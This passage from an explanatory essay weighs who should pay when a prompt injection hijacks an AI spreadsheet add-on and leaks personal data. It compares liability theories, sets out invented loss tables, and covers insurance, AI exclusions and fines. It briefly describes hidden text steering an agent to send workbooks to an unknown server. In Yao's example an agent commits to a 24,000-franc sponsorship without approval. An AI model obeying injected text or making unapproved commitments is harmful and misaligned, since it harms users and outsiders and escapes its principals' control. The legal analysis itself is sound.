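Most of these rules require a court to consider responsibility, but none explains how to compare the responsibility of a customer that installed a risky tool with that of the developer that built it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability along the chain of companies behind an AI agent. Several competing principles could fill this gap.

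One view is that the customer should pay because it chose the tool. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, supports a version of this with what he calls the Downstream Principle. His premise is that no party can make promises on another's behalf. Whoever receives an offer is free to refuse it, so responsibility lies with the recipient that accepts. The model only returns text, which the add-on does not have to act on, and the customer does not have to use the add-on. Burgess expects the agent to shield its user from harm and clean up any damage to outsiders, but he holds the user finally responsible for using the whole chain.

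The argument depends on the recipient knowing what it is accepting. The customer accepted a spreadsheet assistant but never saw the hidden text or agreed to obey it. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) warns that AI systems can create an illusion of user control, and a setting that blocks edits but lets scripts run fits that description. The 40,000 people are furthest downstream and did not accept anything.

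The case against the developer rests on its control over how the add-on works. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, compares an AI agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor sets the goal and usually isn't liable for the contractor's choice of methods. In Yao's example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept, it agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. He had set the goal but never approved that way of reaching it. Yao would place responsibility on the company that let the agent make such a commitment without asking.

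The same reasoning fits the PromptArmor demonstration quite well, because the user wanted help with a financial model and had no say in whether the add-on could send the model to an unknown server. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that a developer can't blame users for failing to intervene if its own design kept them from seeing what the agent was doing. Yao notes that California's AB 316 stops companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from defending themselves merely by saying that it acted autonomously. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites legal scholars, including Sharkey and Gordon-Tapiero, who would hold companies that build AI applications liable, partly to encourage safer designs.

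The contractor comparison is weak because a human contractor can pay for the harm, whereas an add-on has no money or legal personality, so someone else must be liable in its place. Yao chooses the company that designed the add-on's powers. A model provider or host could also have limited the damage. An attacker's plan also differs from an agent's own bad choice of method.

Some people blame the model provider because its model followed the injected text. Secure Agentics' *Who is actually accountable?* argues that AI companies sell a technology they know to be vulnerable to prompt injection, disclaim liability in their terms, and leave the organisation that uses it to pay. Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, negligence claims against the developers of such models, but mainly has physical injuries in mind. According to Legal IT Insider, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks the developers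 of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain. That gives a provider limited protection here, because prompt injection is foreseeable. A better defence is that the provider did not decide what actions its model's answers could trigger.

The claimants suing Salesforce come closest to the view that the host should pay for a leak because it can stop one for all its users at once.

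### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

Under Calabresi's approach, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply bears the loss, regardless of blame. He developed it with Jon Hirschoff in a 1972 article that Yao cites. *AI and the law* (2024) justifies the approach on the ground that if the law makes anyone else pay, society spends more than it needs to for the same amount of safety.

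Suppose each of the four companies could have prevented the leak in the invented case:

| Precaution | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| All 200 customers move personal data to separate files, at $2,000 each | $400,000 |
| The developer blocks unknown servers | $100,000 |
| The host changes its permissions | $1,000,000 |
| The provider retrains its model | $5,000,000 |

On these invented figures, the developer should pay. But if the host's change protects the users of 50 add-ons, it costs only $20,000 per add-on, and the host becomes the party that can prevent the leak most cheaply. If the provider's retraining protects 1,000 add-ons, it costs only $5,000 per add-on, though no retraining is likely to stop every attack. The answer depends heavily on how many add-ons a court counts, and a court deciding one case may consider only the add-on involved in it.

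People who use this test also disagree about its result. The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* argues that the firm using a general AI model is usually better placed than the provider to prevent breaches of securities law. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites studies that found AI developers tend to be the cheapest avoiders. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a broker knows securities law better than a model provider does, while a clinic doesn't know more about prompt injection than the company that built its add-on.

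Charging the whole loss to the company that could have avoided it at the lowest cost also gives the others less reason to take precautions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on the economist Steven Shavell to argue that if several parties can each reduce a risk, a party with nothing to lose will spend too little on safety. This is a good reason to give each of the four companies a share of the loss, even a small one.

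An economic model also supports dividing the loss, but for a different reason. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) simulates a supply chain with five layers of producers and a layer of consumers. It compares a rule that spreads liability along the chain with one that makes each company pay only for the loss it directly causes the next. Spreading works a little like insurance, since companies regularly pay small amounts and face fewer enormous bills. That would suit a small developer, but the simulation doesn't concern data leaks and doesn't establish what each party's share should be.

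The industry prefers to describe security as a shared responsibility. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, divides the work among model developers, deployers who offer agents to users, tool suppliers, the outside services agents interact with, and users. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* says guidance should match what each party controls. The Forum expects model developers to keep working on defences against injection, deployers to restrict and monitor their agents, and users to decide how far to trust those agents. In the invented case, the add-on developer is mainly a deployer in this sense.

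The Forum's security brief gives a sensible account of who should do what, but it doesn't cover who should pay for a loss. It also comes from companies that would benefit if others shared the cost. A court could still use it as evidence of what careful companies do, and a deployer that skipped a measure on its list would find it harder to argue that the measure was unusual.

Dean Ball would let companies agree in advance on their shares of the loss. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he imagines AI systems negotiating contracts that price each use, with a hospital getting less generous terms than a florist. In return, AI companies would be protected from negligence claims. Ball suggests that the contracts could also provide compensation for people outside the deal who are harmed by a prompt injection. A reader objected that this misses the central question, because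 an injured outsider has no contract with the AI company. The objection is strong here because 40,000 people would depend on terms that four companies wrote for themselves.

### Three changes to the facts

The principles are easier to judge when the facts change. The amounts below are again invented, and show one plausible way for a court to divide the $2 million:

| Facts | Customer | Developer | Model provider | Host |
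|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | $800,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| The user ignored a clear warning | $1,200,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| The developer had known of the flaw for months | $400,000 | $1,200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| The host offered only all-or-nothing permissions | $700,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |

If the user ignored a warning, Burgess's principle strongly supports holding the customer responsible, because its employee saw the danger and accepted it. Yao would also increase the customer's share, but only if the warning was specific and proportionate to the risk. "This action will send 12 workbooks to an unknown server" would qualify, but "AI can make mistakes" would not.

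Calabresi's test also seems to favour a developer that rarely shows warnings, since the user can easily read one and click "no". A user who sees many warnings has to read them all to find the one that matters. If each of the customer's 50 employees sees 50 warnings a day and spends ten seconds on each, the company loses almost seven hours of work every day. Most people would soon stop reading. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that users may click through such requests, which then create only an illusion of oversight. A developer therefore deserves more credit for a warning if it shows one a month than if it shows fifty a day.

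The affected people's compensation should stay the same, because they ignored nothing, but the customer's own damages could be reduced. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version of the UK Taskforce's statement covers contributory negligence, a partial defence that reduces the damages of a claimant who was also careless. A developer could raise this defence against the customer's $600,000 claim.

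*The developer had been told of the flaw months earlier.* Almost every principle now supports placing the loss on the developer. It designed the permissions, knew they were dangerous and could have prevented the harm with an update. Burgess also accepts that a negligent policy can shift the blame. The customer could hardly have accepted a risk that the developer had not disclosed. If the developer had passed on the warning and advised customers to switch off the add-on, a customer that kept using it would deserve a much larger share of the loss. The model provider might also pay more than the table suggests if the same researcher had warned it.

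*The host allowed only all-or-nothing permissions.* The customer's choice means less here, because it could only accept access to the whole account or do without the add-on. The developer has a partial excuse for requesting that access, but it could have written its software to open only the current workbook. That limit may fail against an injection, though, if the attacker's script can use the add-on's full permissions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends limits outside the agent's reasoning that planted text can't override. A limit on the host's own servers is one of the most reliable of these, so the host is the natural party to pay more under either of the last two principles.

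### What insurance covers

The companies' insurance may matter as much as how the court divides the loss, because a company's share is worth little to the affected people if the company cannot pay it. A cyber policy usually covers the policyholder's own costs, such as investigators, lawyers, notification and lost business, as well as claims from people whose data leaked. Technology suppliers often also buy errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims that their product or service failed. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that privacy and data risks may fall under cyber, technology errors and omissions, or general liability policies, depending on the facts.

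Suppose the customer has a cyber policy that pays up to $1 million. The customer has spent $600,000 on its response and owes $800,000 in compensation, a total of $1.4 million. The insurer pays $1 million, and the customer pays the other $400,000 plus the fine. If the developer is insolvent and the customer also has to cover the developer's $700,000, the insurer still pays only $1 million.

An insurer that has paid can usually take over the customer's claim against the developer, but it gets no better claim than the customer had. If the customer accepted an $18,000 cap on the developer's liability, the insurer may be unable to recover more. Insurers also check what customers told them. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, alleging that the company had wrongly said it used multi-factor authentication. The company agreed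 to the cancellation. A customer that wrongly tells its insurer it reviews every add-on could face a similar suit.

The developer's insurance could help compensate the affected people if the developer becomes insolvent. In the UK, a 2010 law lets people with a claim against an insolvent company bring it directly against the company's insurer. If the developer's policy had $500,000 left, others would have to cover only $200,000 of the developer's share. But the same hidden text might hijack many customers' add-ons, and those customers would all claim from one policy.

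### Exclusions for AI

Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI, so policyholders could argue that AI-related losses were covered. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now ending this "silent" cover, sometimes by explicitly covering AI but more often by excluding it.

In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced one of the broadest AI exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that it is meant for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies. It excludes claims over the use or development of AI and over a breach of any legal duty concerning AI. A developer that sells only an AI add-on would have almost no errors and omissions cover for it if its policy included this exclusion.

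In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, added three optional exclusions for general liability policies. One excludes bodily injury and property damage from generative AI, another excludes "personal and advertising injury" from it, which can include publishing private information, and the third excludes both. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI that covers any trained system able to create text, images or code, which plainly includes a spreadsheet chatbot.

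These forms may affect coverage for a leak less than they appear to. Many general liability policies have excluded the disclosure of personal data for about a decade, so a careful company would already have bought cyber insurance for that risk. The forms would matter more if a hijacked add-on caused an injury like that of the blackmailed psychotherapy patients. The biggest concern for a company is a Berkley-style clause in the cyber or errors and omissions policy it relies on.

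It's not yet clear how many insurers will use the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were filing them with state regulators and that she expected rapid adoption, though she thought some would prefer to cover AI for a higher premium. She said no leading case had yet shown how courts would read the new wording. An insurer would argue that the leak arose from generative AI because the model issued the command, while the customer would argue that it arose from a thief's instructions and poor permissions, which have caused leaks without AI for years. The insurer's reading looks stronger if the exclusion uses the broad phrase "arising out of".

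### Can a company pass on a fine?

If a regulator fines the customer $400,000, the customer can't use Article 82(5) or the 1978 Act to make the developer pay 35% of the fine. Article 82(5) lets a company claim back only compensation, and the 1978 Act also concerns damage that people have suffered.

A customer fined for a data protection breach could try to recover the money from its supplier under a contract, but in England that may fail. In *Safeway Stores v Twigger* (2010), a supermarket chain facing a competition fine tried to recover it from its own former directors and employees. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the company was personally responsible for the penalty, which required intentional or negligent conduct. A data protection fine for the customer's own negligence looks similar, though no English court seems to have decided whether a supplier's indemnity can cover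 one.

Insurance for fines meets the same objection, that a penalty loses much of its effect if someone else pays it. Policies often promise to cover fines "where insurable by law", which may amount to very little. In 2018 the insurance broker Aon and the law firm DLA Piper surveyed 30 European countries and found only two, Finland and Norway, where a company could generally insure against GDPR fines. American states vary, and are least likely to allow it for deliberate wrongdoing. The cost of defending an investigation is easier to insure, so the insurer might pay the customer's lawyers to contest the $400,000 fine but leave the customer to pay whatever remains of it.
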